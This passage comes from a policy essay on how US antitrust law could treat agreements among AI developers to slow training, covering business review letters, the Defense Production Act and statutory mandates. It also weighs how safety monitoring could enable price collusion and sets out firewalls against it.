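| Agency guidance | Probably, for safety tests and incidents | Doubtful | A later administration can withdraw it |
| Standard-setting | Yes, by testing against the standard | Loss of a certificate | Hard to use for a general slowdown |
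| Exemption for sharing information | Yes, for data about risks | No | Does not protect the restraint itself |
| Government-supervised agreement | Yes | Possibly, if the approved plan includes them | Depends on the president |
| Statutory mandate | Yes, by a regulator | Yes, under the law | Congress has to pass it |

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start a joint project. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intention. Felstead suspects that developers have held back from asking because the request would draw attention to their plan, and an unclear answer would then leave them worse off. They could lower that risk by first asking about monitoring alone, with no limit on training and no penalties.

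General guidance would help more companies at once, but the agencies offer little. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, opposed the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). So his suspicion of an exemption doesn't rule out support for guidance. The agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May. In its comment, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested guidance on AI safety and security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

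The old guidelines would not have helped a safety cartel much. They presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with their joint research. An agreement that met either test would leave many rivals free to race. A safety cartel needs to include nearly every leading developer to hold together, and antitrust authorities have the most reason to worry about an agreement that broad.

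The agencies can act faster in an emergency. The law firm Pillsbury recalls that during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies issued a joint statement on collaboration, promising to answer companies' requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar statement on AI could let developers find out quickly whether they may share test results, although it would not bind private plaintiffs.

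The law already gives standard-setting some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion in the earlier example. For standards bodies, however, the Act protects the organisation itself and not the companies that take part. It also doesn't cover agreements by research ventures that restrict the supply of products. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review.

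Another model is a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent or reduce "frontier model risk". This exemption would make an auditor's warnings to rival firms much safer legally. But a promise to stop training is more than an exchange of information, so the draft would protect the monitoring of a pause better than it would protect the agreement to pause.

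The Defense Production Act comes closer to what a safety cartel needs. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for the national defence, and the companies gain a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take to carry out those agreements. If the approved plan included inspections and forfeited deposits, the defence might cover them. The government would have to argue that slowing AI development serves national defence, which would be awkward for an administration that wants American developers to outpace China. A president could also end the arrangement.

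A statute requiring developers to slow down would best avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another. A regulator could also inspect them and impose penalties. This is one advantage of the legislation that Amodei turned to in November. But members would still risk antitrust liability if they privately added stricter limits or their own fines.

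### How monitoring could help firms raise prices

Even a lawful monitoring system could make ordinary collusion easier, as the Danish authorities found when they published the price of concrete. This could happen among AI developers even if they didn't share prices, because they can tell how much a rival can sell from figures on its computing power.

Suppose developer B has 100 customers and considers raising its price by 10%. If it knows its only rival can serve just 5 more customers, it can lose no more than 5, and its revenue rises from 100 to at least 104.5. If the rival could serve 30 more, B's revenue could fall to 77. A monitor's report that the rival is almost at full capacity would therefore make the price rise safe, even though nobody had discussed prices.

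Other figures would create similar problems:

| What the monitor may see | What rivals could do with it | A possible firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to serve customers | Raise prices when others have no spare capacity | Tell rivals only whether research stayed within the limit |
| Dates of training runs | Time their own launches to avoid competition | Keep the dates confidential until the model is on sale |
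| Results of safety tests | Learn what a rival's next product can do | Describe the danger, but withhold the other scores |
| Planned chip purchases | Agree silently not to expand | Count chips only after delivery |

Before anyone proposed embedded evaluators, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that cooperation between AI developers could weaken competition on price or output, slow progress or make products more alike. It called for antitrust procedures to govern joint work.

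An older American rule shows roughly what such procedures could require. Until 2023, the agencies generally accepted surveys of prices and wages among hospitals if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five hospitals, with none contributing more than 25%. Six AI developers could satisfy the minimum of five, but they would exceed the 25% limit if one of them had a third of the computing power. The members would do better to receive only the monitor's verdicts, without any figures. The monitor could still use live data, so the delay that protects competition would not add to the detection lag.

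The rules should also bar staff who deal with the monitor from setting prices, planning launches or buying chips, and prevent inspectors from moving to a rival's pricing or product team soon after they leave. Antitrust lawyers could approve the agenda of every joint meeting and stop any discussion that strayed from it. A government observer would make these rules more credible, though the companies might then speak less openly about their failures.

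What the developers agree to limit also matters. A cap on all computing power would limit how many customers each developer could serve, so prices would probably rise even if the firewalls worked perfectly. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research would leave developers free to use the rest of their chips to compete for customers.
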